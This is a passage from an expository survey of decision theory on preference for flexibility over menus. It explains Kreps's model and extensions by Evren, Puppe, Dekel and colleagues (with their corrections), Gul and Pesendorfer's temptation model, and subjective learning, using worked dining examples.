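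This requires a measure of how far apart two menus are. In *Preference for Flexibility* (Evren, 2020), the items form a compact metric space, meaning that any two items have a distance between them and every infinite sequence of items has a subsequence that converges to an item in the space. The menus are the compact subsets, which include their limit points. The Hausdorff distance between menus A and B is the larger of two numbers: the greatest distance from an item in A to its nearest item in B, and the greatest distance from an item in B to its nearest item in A.

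For example, let A offer steaks of 200 and 300 grams and B offer steaks of 210, 300 and 330 grams. Every steak in A is within 10 grams of one in B. But the 330-gram steak in B is 30 grams from the nearest one in A, so the Hausdorff distance is 30 grams.

A menu preference is continuous if, whenever menus A₁, A₂, A₃, … converge to A and each is at least as good as B, A is also at least as good as B, and the same holds for "at most as good as". A menu with steaks of 200 and 201 grams is close to one with only the 200-gram steak, and the distance between the menus shrinks to zero as the second steak's weight approaches 200 grams. The diner can therefore value a near-duplicate under continuity, but the value it adds must shrink to zero as the difference in weight does.

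Kreps observed that a representation with continuous utilities makes the menu preference continuous. In a passage that Evren quotes, he adds that the converse seems reasonable but that he couldn't prove it. The utilities in his own construction are only lower semicontinuous, so utility can drop suddenly at a limit but can't jump up. It can drop in the states above because dishes outside a closed menu s, which have utility 1, can come arbitrarily close to a dish on s, which has utility 0.

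With utilities like this, there may be no best item. Let the menu be the interval [0, 1] and let f(x) = x for x below 1, with f(1) = 0. This function is lower semicontinuous. The agent can get 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999, but nothing on the menu gives it 1, although the supremum is 1 and the formula values the menu accordingly. We wanted to explain the value of a menu by the item the agent will later choose from it, and here there is no such item. (The particular states in Kreps's construction avoid this problem because their utilities take only two values. But then a diner in one of these moods sees all the difference in the world between two steaks that no scale could tell apart.)

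Replacing the jump with a distance, so that an item's utility in state s is its distance from s, makes utility continuous but can introduce tastes that the agent doesn't have. Suppose a diner always likes cold soup best, hot soup second and lukewarm soup least, and that cold is at 0, lukewarm at 0.3 and hot at 1 on a temperature scale. The menu with only lukewarm soup is closed. Hot soup is 0.7 away from it and cold soup only 0.3 away, so hot has higher utility than cold in this state. With a strictly increasing aggregator, the diner would then strictly prefer to have hot soup added to a menu that already has cold. To avoid this, the items at or below *every* utility level must form a closed menu, so a continuous utility needs a nested family of closed menus that grows without jumps.

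In a paper first drafted in 2007 and published in 2020, Evren proved that a preference for flexibility over menus drawn from a compact metric space of items has a representation in which the aggregator and every future utility function are continuous. The result still requires ordinal submodularity. Dekel and colleagues can derive this condition from preference for flexibility and an independence axiom because their agent ranks menus of lotteries, but without lotteries it has to be assumed.

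A continuous function reaches its maximum on a compact menu, so in every subjective state there is a best item for the agent to choose. We can therefore interpret the value of flexibility as the value of choosing well later. This doesn't show that the agent will choose this way, which was already in doubt for finite menus.

Continuity does not bring back the sum, as a slightly more elaborate version of the steak example shows. For each n = 1, 2, 3, …, take three items aₙ, bₙ and cₙ, and let all of them converge to one worthless item as n grows. Value the menus within group n as follows, and value any other menu at the total for its groups:

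| Menu | Value, as a multiple of 1/4ⁿ |
|---|---|
| {bₙ} or {cₙ} | 0.1 |
| {aₙ} | 0.25 |
| {bₙ, cₙ} | 0.3 |
| {aₙ, cₙ} | 0.5 |
| {aₙ, bₙ} | 1 |
| {aₙ, bₙ, cₙ} | 2 |

Every item except the worthless one improves every menu that lacks it, so both axioms hold, and the ranking is continuous because the later groups matter less and less. Adding c₁ to {a₁, b₁} raises the value from 1/4 to 1/2, and adding it to {a₁} raises the value from 1/16 to 1/8. If we relabel the values so that a sum represents the ranking, the second step must become at least as big as the first. Adding c₂ to {a₂, b₂} also raises the value from 1/16 to 1/8, so by the same reasoning the step from 1/64 to 1/32 must be at least as big as that one, and so on. Infinitely many steps of at least a fixed size would then have to fit between the worthless item and the menu worth 1/2.

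This setting therefore requires a general aggregator. Evren notes that the aggregators can take the form of a Choquet integral, a kind of weighted average in which the weight on two states together need not equal the sum of their separate weights. Nehring gets an ordinary expected value by having the agent rank acts, which can yield different menus in different states of the world, such as dinner at one restaurant if it rains and at another if it doesn't. A ranking of acts shows how the agent weighs the size of a gain against its probability, which a ranking of menus alone does not show.

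### Agents that cannot rank every pair of menus

Evren also covers incomplete menu preferences, where for some pairs of menus the agent finds neither at least as good as the other. A collection of aggregators then replaces the single one, and menu A is at least as good as menu B exactly when every aggregator gives A at least as high a value as B. Economists call this a Pareto order, after the rule that society should prefer one option to another if every member does.

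Suppose a diner gets utility 1 from the dish she is in the mood for and 0 from the other. One aggregator puts a weight of 0.7 on the steak mood and 0.3 on the chicken mood, and another reverses the weights. {steak} is worth 0.7 under the first aggregator and 0.3 under the second, while {chicken} is worth 0.3 and 0.7, so she can't rank them. But she prefers {steak, chicken} to either, because it is worth 1 under both aggregators. She knows what she might want and is undecided only about how much each mood should count.

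This gives her a reason to book the restaurant with both dishes even if she hasn't settled the weights. Incompleteness also arises, and is less welcome, when theorists try to model a liking for choice itself.

### A liking for choice that has to jump

Puppe (1995), in *Freedom of choice and rational decisions*, considers an agent with no uncertainty about its tastes that nevertheless values having a choice. Items are points in a space of at least two dimensions, such as meals with different amounts of steak and potatoes, and menus are finite. The menu preference agrees with the item preference on one-item menus. He asks for three more things:

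- *Preference-basedness.* Replacing an item on a menu with another that is at least as good never makes the menu worse.
- *Minimal preference for freedom.* Every menu with two or more items is strictly better than at least one smaller menu drawn from it.
- *Continuity.* If the items on a menu change very slightly, its ranking against other menus doesn't suddenly change.

Puppe proves that no menu preference satisfies all three if the agent's preference over items is complete. With two or more dimensions and continuous preferences, there is a meal x₀ and a sequence of other meals x₁, x₂, x₃, … that are all exactly as good as x₀ and converge to it. (A little more steak can make up for slightly fewer potatoes.) By minimal preference for freedom, {x₀, x₁} is strictly better than one of its two meals on its own, and since the meals are equally good, it is strictly better than {x₀}. By preference-basedness,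 replacing x₁ with any later meal makes no difference, so all the pairs {x₀, xⱼ} are equally good. These pairs converge to {x₀}, so by continuity {x₀} must be at least as good as {x₀, x₁}, which is a contradiction.

The conflict disappears if we drop any one of the requirements. The standard model values a menu at its best item, so it gives no weight to freedom. A lexicographic rule, which compares best items first, then second-best items and so on, gives weight to freedom but isn't continuous. It ranks a single meal slightly better than x above a menu of two meals that are both as good as x, but reverses the ranking as soon as the slight advantage disappears. Puppe also describes a rule that adds a measure of how spread out the menu is to the best item's utility. That rule is continuous and favours larger menus, but it can rank a worse item above a better one if the worse item adds more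 variety.

I think preference-basedness is the requirement to give up, and the reason is clear enough from the proof, but this is a personal opinion and doesn't belong in a theorem.

Near-duplicates should add very little freedom. A rule that values variety can meet this requirement because the gain from xⱼ shrinks as xⱼ approaches x₀. Preference-basedness prevents the gain from shrinking, because it makes all equally good replacements count the same, however similar they are to what was there before.

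Puppe considers an objection along these lines. Someone who likes travelling by blue car at least as much as by train might still feel freer with a train and a red car than with a blue car and a red car. He replies that much of the example's force comes from uncertainty about future preferences, which his model excludes. If so, the theorem does not apply to Kreps's diner. On some days the traveller won't want to drive, and then the train is worth having but a second car is not. A traveller with several possible moods therefore violates preference-basedness for reasons that concern only the journey.

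Puppe himself considers incomplete preferences over items. In one of his examples, the agent prefers one item to another only if the difference in utility reaches some threshold, however small, and otherwise cannot compare them. Two menus are compared by pooling their items and setting aside any item that is less preferred than another in the pool. A menu is at least as good as the other if it contains all the items that remain. With a threshold of 1 and meals worth 7, 7.4 and 5, the agent strictly prefers having the first two meals to having either alone, and gains nothing from adding the third. The proof of the impossibility no longer works, because the agent no longer finds any two distinct items exactly equally good.

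But Puppe shows that slightly stronger versions of his conditions are inconsistent even for incomplete preferences, if we also require that strict preferences between menus persist under small changes. He still finds the main result intuitive, because an agent that knows in every respect what it wants has little reason to care about having a choice, while one with vague preferences may do well to put off the decision.

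### Keeping options open because they are hard to compare

Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, turn that thought into the rule that an agent in doubt leaves its options open. They distinguish a complete ranking of menus, which describes the agent's behaviour, from an incomplete ranking, which represents what the agent is sure of. Where the incomplete ranking doesn't compare two menus, the rule decides in favour of flexibility.

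Under the continuity and independence assumptions that are usual for menus of lotteries, any indecision, however slight, forces the agent to prefer flexibility everywhere. For example, a dieter might be unable to decide between two main courses but sure that she would rather not see the dessert list. She can't follow the rule for the main courses and still prefer the menu without desserts, unless she gives up one of the other assumptions. Real dieters are probably not so constrained, and it seems more natural to question independence, which ties the ranking of some menus to the ranking of their mixtures with others, than to question the dieter's preferences.

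Indecision about items and uncertainty about future tastes may be the same thing. Koida (2018), in *Indecisiveness, preference for flexibility, and a unique subjective state space*, starts with a ranking of items and a ranking of menus, and gives conditions under which a single set of utility functions explains both. The agent ranks one item above another only when all the functions agree, and the same functions are its subjective states, the tastes it thinks it may have when it chooses from a menu. For example, a diner who can't rank steak and chicken thinks she may prefer either one later, so she values a menu that offers both. Kraus and Sagi (2002) reach a similar result for choices over time. Their agent can only partly rank its future decisions but wants its earlier and later choices to be consistent, which requires it to value flexibility.

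All of this assumes that waiting helps. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, study an agent that expects to be just as unable to compare the items when the time comes to choose. Their example is the mother in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, who must decide which of her two children will live and would surely rather not have had the choice. For two items x and y that such an agent can't compare,

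{x} ≻ {x, y} and {y} ≻ {x, y}.

This reverses the steak-and-chicken pattern and also differs from temptation. Someone who fears being tempted by y prefers {x} to {x, y}, but does not prefer {y} to {x, y}, because the larger menu at least leaves a chance of choosing x.

Arlegi and colleagues distinguish two forms of this aversion. In the intrinsic form, adding an item makes a menu worse if the agent can't compare it with at least one item already there. In the instrumental form, only comparisons among the undominated items matter. Suppose a vegetarian has a menu with a vegetarian dish and chicken, and the restaurant adds turkey. She has never formed a preference between chicken and turkey. The larger menu is worse under the intrinsic form but just as good under the instrumental form, because she would order the vegetarian dish either way. Adding a second vegetarian dish that she can't compare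 with the first would make the menu worse under both forms.

They prove that each form corresponds to a set of axioms on the menu preference, and that the menu preference uniquely determines the agent's preference over items: x is preferred to y exactly when {x, y} is strictly better than {y}. To get this, they assume that the agent is never indifferent between two items, so whenever the agent prefers neither, the choice is a dilemma. This assumption fits a choice like Sophie's better than a choice between two identical tins of soup.

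An agent that can resolve its doubts with effort falls between one that expects them to clear up on their own and one that expects them to stay. Ortoleva (2008), in *The Price of Flexibility*, represents the value of a menu as the value of its contents minus the expected disutility of thinking about what to choose. If steak and chicken together are worth 9, steak alone is worth 7, and choosing between them takes thought with a disutility of 3, the diner prefers the steak-only menu, because 9 − 3 is less than 7.

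| What the agent expects of its doubts about x and y | Ranking of the menus |
|---|---|
| They will clear up before the choice | {x, y} is better than {x} and {y} |
| They will clear up with costly thought | Depends on the cost |
| They will remain | {x, y} is worse than {x} and {y} |

Arlegi and colleagues connect the different kinds of doubt an agent can have to Amartya Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, which the agent may yet resolve, and assertive incompleteness, which it regards as final. They use this distinction to work out how far a dislike of unresolved comparisons can coexist with a preference for flexibility. *Flexibility of Choice Versus Reduction of Ambiguity* treats the trade-off as a problem for a social planner who chooses menus for people unable to compare all the alternatives. In that setting, the best menu is one on which people can compare all the items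 with one another, and to which the planner can add nothing without losing that property.

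## Menus of lotteries and the identification of future tastes

A ranking of menus that satisfies Kreps's axioms fits at least one set of possible future tastes, but it often fits several, and these may have nothing in common. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who ranks menus only by how many items they have. (Some economists use the same ranking to measure freedom of choice.) Suppose the items are steak, chicken and tofu. Either of these sets of three moods could explain the ranking:

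| | Tied mood 1 | Tied mood 2 | Tied mood 3 | Strict mood 1 | Strict mood 2 | Strict mood 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tofu | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In each tied mood the diner has a favourite dish and likes the other two equally. In the strict moods she never likes two dishes equally, so the two sets of moods have no ranking of the dishes in common. Yet both sets rank longer menus above shorter ones. Adding up the utility of the best available dish in each mood gives menus of one, two and three dishes the values 4, 5 and 6 for the three tied moods, and 3, 5 and 6 for the three strict moods. Using all six moods gives the same ranking, with values of 7, 10 and 12.

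This makes it hard to say that the diner acts as if she had particular tastes in mind. It also makes it hard to compare how uncertain people are by counting their possible moods, since the same ranking here comes from three moods or from six. We can't ask how likely a mood is until we know which moods there are. If two people sign a contract that leaves one of them a choice, the other will want to know what that person may come to prefer.

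The diner's ranking of menus doesn't reveal how she combines her moods either. Suppose she has the tied moods, but values a menu by multiplying its best utilities in moods 1 and 2 and then adding its best utility in mood 3. Each dish alone is worth 3, steak and chicken together 5, the other two pairs 4, and the full menu 6. Dekel and colleagues show that adding the best utilities in three different moods gives the same order. In those moods steak is worth 3, 0 and 4, chicken 0, 3 and 4, and tofu 1, 1 and 5. Each dish alone is then worth 7, steak and chicken together 10, the other two pairs 9, and the full menu 11.

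### A coin toss between dishes

Dekel and colleagues solve these problems by letting menus contain lotteries. For example, a diner could order a coin toss between two dishes and eat whichever one comes up. Dekel and colleagues assume that in every mood she values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the dishes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

A menu has two options, steak and a coin toss between chicken and tofu. We then add a third, a coin toss between steak and chicken.

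| | Tied 1 | Tied 2 | Tied 3 | Strict 1 | Strict 2 | Strict 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken or tofu | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Best of these | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Steak or chicken | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With the tied moods, the original menu is worth 5, and the new option is never better than what the diner already had, so the value stays at 5. With the strict moods, the original menu is worth 4.5, and the new option raises the value to 5 because it is the best one in strict mood 2. The two explanations have the same implications for every menu of ordinary dishes, but only the strict moods imply that this diner would want the extra coin toss.

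Dekel and colleagues point out that a diner probably cares about the spice, texture and temperature of her food, and that she can judge these only roughly from a dish's name. In that sense many ordinary dishes are lotteries, even though few restaurants deliberately randomize what they serve.

### The axioms

Let B be a finite set of items. A lottery assigns a probability to each item, and a menu is now any nonempty set of lotteries. To mix menus x and z with weight λ on x, take each lottery β in x and each lottery γ in z and form the lottery λβ + (1 − λ)γ. The resulting menu is λx + (1 − λ)z. Dekel and colleagues use these axioms:

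- *Order.* The ranking of menus is complete and transitive.
- *Continuity.* If x ≻ y, then every menu close enough to x is better than y, and x is better than every menu close enough to y.
- *Nontriviality.* At least one menu is strictly better than another.
- *Indifference to randomisation.* Adding every random mixture of the lotteries already on a menu makes the menu neither better nor worse.
- *Independence.* If x ≻ y, then λx + (1 − λ)z ≻ λy + (1 − λ)z for every menu z and every λ above 0 and up to 1.

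Indifference to randomisation is a weak requirement. A diner who prefers steak to chicken tonight gains nothing from the option of a coin toss between them, and if she likes both equally, the toss is no better than either. Independence is much stronger and, together with order and continuity, implies indifference to randomisation.

To see the case for independence, suppose someone tosses a coin at noon. Heads gives the diner a menu of steak and chicken, and tails gives her only tofu. Replacing the steak-and-chicken menu with a better one should make this arrangement better, because the replacement matters only on heads. A mixed menu instead offers her a toss between steak and tofu and a toss between chicken and tofu, and she has to pick one before the coin lands. Dekel and colleagues argue that the timing shouldn't matter to her. If she will have expected-utility tastes tonight, she will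 pick the steak toss exactly when she would have picked steak over chicken, so she faces the same chances of the same dishes.

The argument assumes that deciding early takes no effort. Suppose instead that choosing between steak and chicken takes effort, as it does for Ortoleva's diner. If the coin lands before she chooses, she makes the effort only when it comes up heads. If it lands afterwards, she makes the effort every time, and half the time it is wasted. She therefore has good reason to care about the timing, and her ranking may violate independence.

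### Three representations and what they determine

In all three of the paper's representations, the agent has an expected-utility taste in each of a set of subjective states, and a menu's value combines the best utility it offers in each state. The representations differ in the aggregator that combines these utilities. The axioms in this table include the later corrections, and all three representations also require order, continuity and nontriviality.

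| Representation | Aggregator | Further axioms | What the ranking determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Any, if every state matters for some comparison | Indifference to randomisation | The states, and essentially the aggregator |
| Ordinal | Strictly increasing | Preference for flexibility and weak independence | The same, with the fewest states that any strictly increasing aggregator allows |
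| Additive | A weighted sum, with positive or negative weights | Independence and a stronger form of continuity | The same, and whether each state's weight is positive or negative |

Weak independence applies only when one menu contains the other. "Essentially" allows for harmless changes, such as reordering the states, or doubling the utilities in one state and adjusting the aggregator to halve them. If there are infinitely many states, two sets of states count as the same when they have the same limit points.

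The proof that the states are unique is geometric. With three dishes, lotteries are points in a triangle whose corners are the dishes, and an expected-utility taste has straight, parallel indifference lines. Suppose a ranking has two representations, and only one includes a mood in which the diner craves tofu. For every mood in either representation, we draw one indifference line and keep only the lotteries on or below it. We place the lines so that each forms part of the edge of the remaining region, x. Removing the line for the tofu mood enlarges x to a region x′.

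In the tofu mood, x′ contains something better than anything in x. In every other mood, the best lottery in x′ still lies on the line for that mood, so the diner gains nothing. The representation without the tofu mood therefore ranks x and x′ as equally good. Dekel and colleagues show that essentially any two menus that differ only in what they offer in the tofu mood reduce to a pair like this. The tofu mood then never affects the ranking, which contradicts the requirement that every state in a representation affect it.

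The same uniqueness makes it possible to tell whether a diner really adds her utilities across moods. Without lotteries, the diner who multiplied her utilities in tied moods 1 and 2 looked just like one who adds them. A menu whose only option is a coin toss between steak and chicken distinguishes the two. The multiplying diner's best utilities from this menu are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so she values it at 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25, although she values steak alone and chicken alone at only 3 each. A weighted sum of expected utilities would have to value the toss at 3, the average of the two dishes' values. Dekel and colleagues report that, in Kreps's original setting, no restriction on future tastes could have distinguished these diners without also excluding some of the rankings that his theorem covers.

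We can also compare people's desire for flexibility. Ann desires more flexibility than Ben if any addition to a menu that makes it strictly better for Ben also makes it strictly better for Ann. Ann then values flexibility in every mood in which Ben does.

These results depend on future tastes having the expected-utility form. Suppose a diner has only one future taste, and values a lottery between steak and chicken at the probability of the likelier dish. She dislikes not knowing what will arrive, so a coin toss between the two is worth 0.5 to her and either dish for certain is worth 1. A menu is then worth the highest chance of steak or the highest chance of chicken it offers, whichever is greater. This is a weak representation with two states, one for steak and one for chicken. The theorem identifies these two states uniquely, even though the diner has only one taste and is certain of it.

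Nehring also obtains uniqueness, by allowing only tastes that sort the items into two levels, good and bad. His answer may differ from the one the other restriction gives.

### The 2007 corrections

Two of the theorems were false as first published. In a corrigendum written with Todd Sarver, Dekel and colleagues give counterexamples and repair both.

Jacob Sagi found the counterexample to the ordinal theorem. Suppose steak, chicken and tofu are worth 0, 0 and 2 in one mood and 0, 1 and 2 in another, and the diner values a menu by multiplying the best utilities it offers in the two moods. Steak alone is worth 0 × 0 = 0. Steak and chicken together are worth 0 × 1 = 0, although the diner does better in the second mood, so no strictly increasing aggregator can represent the ranking. If both menus are mixed half and half with tofu, the steak menu is worth 1 × 1 = 1 and the steak-and-chicken menu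 is worth 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. The original weak independence axiom allowed this change from indifference to preference because it only required mixing to preserve strict preferences. The corrected axiom requires mixing to preserve indifference as well.

The additive theorem needed a stronger continuity axiom. Christopher Chambers noticed a gap in the proof, and the corrigendum gives a counterexample. It uses infinitely many moods that converge to a limiting mood, with the nth at a distance of 1/n² from it. For each of these moods, the ranking adds the best utility a menu offers in that mood and subtracts the best utility it offers in the limiting mood. Each difference is at most 1/n², so the total is finite for every menu, and the ranking is continuous and satisfies independence. But the positive weights add up to infinity, and so do the negative ones, so some small changes to a menu have disproportionately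 large effects, which is impossible in a sum with finite total weight.

The extra axiom, L continuity, rules this out. It requires two fixed menus, x* and x₊, and a number N such that, whenever x and y are within a distance ε of each other and ε is less than 1/N,

(1 − Nε)x + Nε x* ≽ (1 − Nε)y + Nε x₊.

In other words, if y differs only slightly from x, a proportionally small chance of x* rather than x₊ must be enough to make up for any advantage y has. The axiom is unnecessary if there are finitely many states. It is also unnecessary if the agent never minds having extra options, so the correction doesn't affect the additive representation of a preference for flexibility.

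### How likely is each taste?

Even with lotteries, the ranking doesn't show how likely each mood is. As with menus of ordinary dishes, only the product of a mood's probability and its utilities matters, so we could double the utilities in one mood, halve its probability, and adjust the other moods to match without changing the ranking. Lotteries show how the diner trades off dishes within a mood, but not whether the steak mood counts for a lot because it is likely or because she would care a lot about dinner in that mood.

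We still need something that the diner values equally in every mood, and Dekel and colleagues suggest money. If her appetite changes with her mood but a dollar is always worth the same to her, we can no longer double all the utilities in one mood, because that would also double the value of a dollar in that mood. Dekel and colleagues leave open which axioms would justify such a representation.

Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses public information instead. In his example, a retailer signs a contract today and orders stock tomorrow. By then she will know whether demand is high or low, but nobody else will. Everyone will know whether consumer confidence is high or low, so the contract can offer her a different menu of orders in each case. He calls such a plan an opportunity act. The retailer values it at

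V(g) = Σᵢ φ(i) Σₛ μᵢ(s) max { Uₛ(q) : q ∈ g(i) },

where φ(i) is the probability of confidence level i, μᵢ(s) is the probability of demand s given that level, g(i) is the menu the contract provides and Uₛ(q) is her profit from order q. Confidence changes how likely each level of demand is but doesn't change the profits.

Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely, and the menu contains two lotteries, one likely to deliver a large order and the other a small order. The retailer will pick the large-order lottery if demand is high. We offer to raise its chance of delivering the large order by 1 percentage point when confidence is high, or by 2 points when confidence is low, and she finds the offers equally good. Either improvement helps only if demand is high, and then each point is worth the same to her. High demand must therefore be twice as likely under high confidence. If a similar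 test with the small-order lottery shows that low demand is half as likely under high confidence, then high demand must have probability ⅔ when confidence is high and ⅓ when it is low.

Rescaling the profits can't change these answers, because the profit from a percentage point appears on both sides of each comparison and cancels out. But the method works only if the public information is informative enough. If demand were equally likely to be high at both levels of confidence, both ratios would be 1 and we would learn nothing. With three levels of demand, two levels of confidence would not be enough. Sadowski's axiom of relevant objective states expresses this requirement in terms of behaviour. If adding A to B makes B better at some level of confidence, then A and B can't be equally good at every level. Given the representation and the probabilities φ, the retailer's beliefs about her tastes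 are unique if and only if she satisfies this axiom.

The assumption that confidence affects only the probabilities is harder to check. Sadowski proves that if a ranking of contracts can be represented with both probabilities and utilities depending on confidence, it can also be represented with only the probabilities depending on it, so choices between contracts cannot refute the assumption. If a large order earned more per unit when confidence was high, an analyst who made the assumption would mistake the extra profit for extra probability. The analyst could avoid this problem by observing the retailer's orders over many days, and Ahn and Sarver connect the ranking of menus to later choices in this way.

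### Wanting fewer options

The additive representation allows states with negative weights, which again represent a wish to commit. When choosing a menu, the agent prefers lower utility in those states.

Without lotteries, we can't even tell which moods she wants to do well. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which the same mood has a positive weight in one representation and a negative weight in another. The disputed mood makes steak worth 0, chicken 1 and tofu 2. The other moods are these:

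| | Steak | Chicken | Tofu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed mood | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mood A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mood B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mood C | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Mood D | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One representation gives the disputed mood a weight of 2, mood A 5, mood B −3 and mood C 1. The other gives the disputed mood a weight of −1, mood A 6 and mood D 3. The values of the menus differ but their order doesn't:

| Menu | Disputed mood positive | Disputed mood negative |
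|---|---|---|
| Steak, chicken | 9 | 11 |
| All three | 8 | 10 |
| Steak, tofu | 7 | 7 |
| Steak | 6 | 6 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 |
| Chicken, tofu | 3 | 4 |
| Tofu | 1 | 1 |

When menus contain lotteries and preferences over menus satisfy independence, the sign of each state is unique. The agent wants flexibility in a positive state and commitment in a negative one, whichever menus she is comparing.

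The best-known model with a negative state concerns temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, imagine a person who in the morning wants a healthy lunch but knows that she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. They value a menu at

V(x) = max { u(a) + v(a) : a ∈ x } − max { v(b) : b ∈ x },

where u is the utility of an item when it is the only one available and v measures how tempting it is. The formula has one positive state, with utility u + v, and one negative state, with utility v.

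Suppose u is 5 for salad and 0 for the burger, and v is 0 for salad and 3 for the burger. The salad-only menu is worth 5 + 0 − 0 = 5, and the burger-only menu is worth 0 + 3 − 3 = 0. If both are available, u + v is 5 for salad and 3 for the burger, so she eats the salad. But the most tempting item has a v of 3, so the menu is worth 5 − 3 = 2. She therefore prefers a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves burgers, although she would order salad at either. The difference of 3 between the values of these two menus is the cost of self-control.

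If the burger were twice as tempting, with a v of 6, she would choose it, because 0 + 6 is more than 5 + 0. The menu with both would be worth 6 − 6 = 0, the same as the menu with only the burger.

Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking of menus of lotteries has this form if and only if it satisfies order, continuity, independence and an axiom they call Set Betweenness:

if x ≽ y, then x ≽ x ∪ y ≽ y.

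The standard model also satisfies Set Betweenness, with x ∼ x ∪ y. In the temptation model, the combined menu may be worse than x because something in y is tempting, but it can't be worse than y. So every finite menu is exactly as good as some menu of at most two of its items, one that the agent will choose and one that tempts her most. Adding a pizza with a u of 1 and a v of 2 to the salad and burger leaves the menu's value at 2, because she neither orders the pizza nor finds it the most tempting item.

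Set Betweenness excludes some ordinary kinds of temptation. Suppose a healthy snack is worth 5 to a person, and resisting a sweet snack and resisting a salty snack each reduce that value by 2. A menu with the healthy snack and one of the others is worth 5 − 2 = 3, but a menu with all three is worth 5 − 4 = 1. This violates Set Betweenness, which doesn't allow the combination of two menus to be worse than both. Dekel and colleagues use sweet and salty snacks to show why their additive representation allows several negative states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that Set Betweenness is too restrictive an account of temptation. Kopylov (2009), in *Finite additive utility representations for preferences over menus*, shows how to determine the numbers of positive and negative states directly from the ranking of menus.

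There is also some disagreement about how to interpret a person's wish to commit. Someone who always gives in behaves like the agents in Robert Strotz's earlier work, who want one thing in the morning and another at lunchtime. If these are two different sets of preferences, removing the burger helps one self and harms the other. Gul and Pesendorfer maintain that the person has the same preferences all day and suffers from temptation, in which case removing the burger makes her better off. Her morning ranking of menus is the same under both accounts.

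### What signed weights rule out

Continuity and independence place no restrictions on rankings of menus of sure items, as Gorno proved for finite sets. In a working paper, he also showed that any complete and transitive ranking of such menus extends to a ranking of menus of lotteries that satisfies both axioms. So we can't detect a violation of independence if we only observe how someone ranks menus of ordinary dishes.

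The example of the reader who will borrow one volume but wants a library with the complete novel illustrates such an extension. She values the complete set at 2 and any smaller selection at 1. In the seven-state formula for her ranking, a menu is worth 2, plus the highest chance that any lottery on the menu gives of each volume, minus, for each pair of volumes, the highest chance that any lottery gives of getting one of the two. If the menu offers volumes themselves rather than lotteries over them, each chance is 0 or 1.

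Now suppose her menu has three tickets, each giving an even chance of one of two volumes, with a different pair on each ticket. Her best chance of getting any particular volume is ½, which adds 1.5 in total. For each pair, one ticket is certain to deliver a volume from that pair, which subtracts 3 in total. The menu is worth 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. If one ticket is removed, the best chances of single volumes still add 1.5, but her best chance of getting a volume from the removed pair falls to ½. The pairs then subtract only 2.5, so the menu is worth 1. She therefore prefers the menu without the third ticket, although she never minds having an extra book to choose from.

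Under any extension that satisfies continuity and independence, she must sometimes prefer a menu without an extra lottery. If she never minded an extra lottery, just as she never minds an extra book, independence would imply ordinal submodularity, which her ranking of books violates. Gorno notes that the lottery assumptions may restrict the ranking of ordinary menus once we add further axioms, and preference for flexibility is one such axiom.

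We can learn about a person's tastes or temptations from menus of ordinary dishes only if we limit the states. For example, Kreps requires every weight to be positive, and Gul and Pesendorfer allow only one positive and one negative state. With these limits, a person's choices among menus can contradict the models.

### Uncertain tastes and uncertain facts

A diner who will order fish if the waiter says it is fresh, and steak otherwise, has settled tastes. But if we only see how she ranks menus of dishes, we can't distinguish her from someone who is unsure whether she will be in the mood for fish.

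Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues (2013), in *A Theory of Subjective Learning*, study an agent who is uncertain only about facts. A menu contains acts, which specify a payoff for each possible state of the world, such as fresh fish or stale fish. The payoffs are already in units of utility, and their value doesn't depend on what the agent learns. After choosing a menu F and before choosing an act, the agent receives some information and revises its probabilities. With finitely many possible revised beliefs π, the menu is worth

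V(F) = Σ p(π) max { Σₛ π(s) f(s) : f ∈ F },

where p(π) is the probability that the agent will hold belief π when it chooses. The analyst observes neither the information nor p.

The agent's preferences satisfy order, continuity, nontriviality, independence, preference for flexibility and Domination. Domination requires that if an act f on the menu pays at least as much as g in every state of the world, adding g makes no difference. No news about the state could make it worth switching from f to g, so such news can't explain why someone would strictly gain from having g available. She may be unsure of her tastes or simply like having options.

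Together these axioms are equivalent to the formula, and they make p unique. An act that pays 1 in every state is worth 1 whatever the agent learns, so it provides the fixed unit of comparison that was missing for moods. Menus can then reveal p. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and an agent can bet on either and win 1 if right. If the menu with both bets is worth 0.8 to the agent, it may expect a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time. Or it may have a 60 per cent chance of learning the weather for certain and a 40 per cent chance of learning nothing, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Adding an option that pays 0.8 for certain distinguishes the two cases. The agent with the forecast gains nothing, because its better bet is already worth 0.8 whichever forecast it receives. The other agent will take the sure payment whenever it learns nothing, so the value of its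 menu rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92.

Dillenberger and colleagues say that agent A has more preference for flexibility than agent B if, whenever A would commit to a single act rather than take some menu, B would too. They prove that in this model, this is true exactly when A's possible beliefs are more spread out than B's around the same average. For example, the agent that may learn the weather for certain has more preference for flexibility than the one with the 80 per cent forecast. David Blackwell had shown in the 1950s that the same condition makes one source of information better than another for every decision.

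The comparison requires both agents to start with the same average beliefs. To compare agents that disagree about how likely rain is, Dillenberger and colleagues consider information that tells an agent which of several groups of states contains the true one. Someone who will learn only whether it rains has two groups, and someone who will also learn how hard it rains has more. A further axiom, Contingent Planning, lets an observer identify these groups from the agent's ranking of menus. It requires the agent to be indifferent between choosing after the news arrives and committing now to receive, in each state, the payoff that its later choice would give it there.

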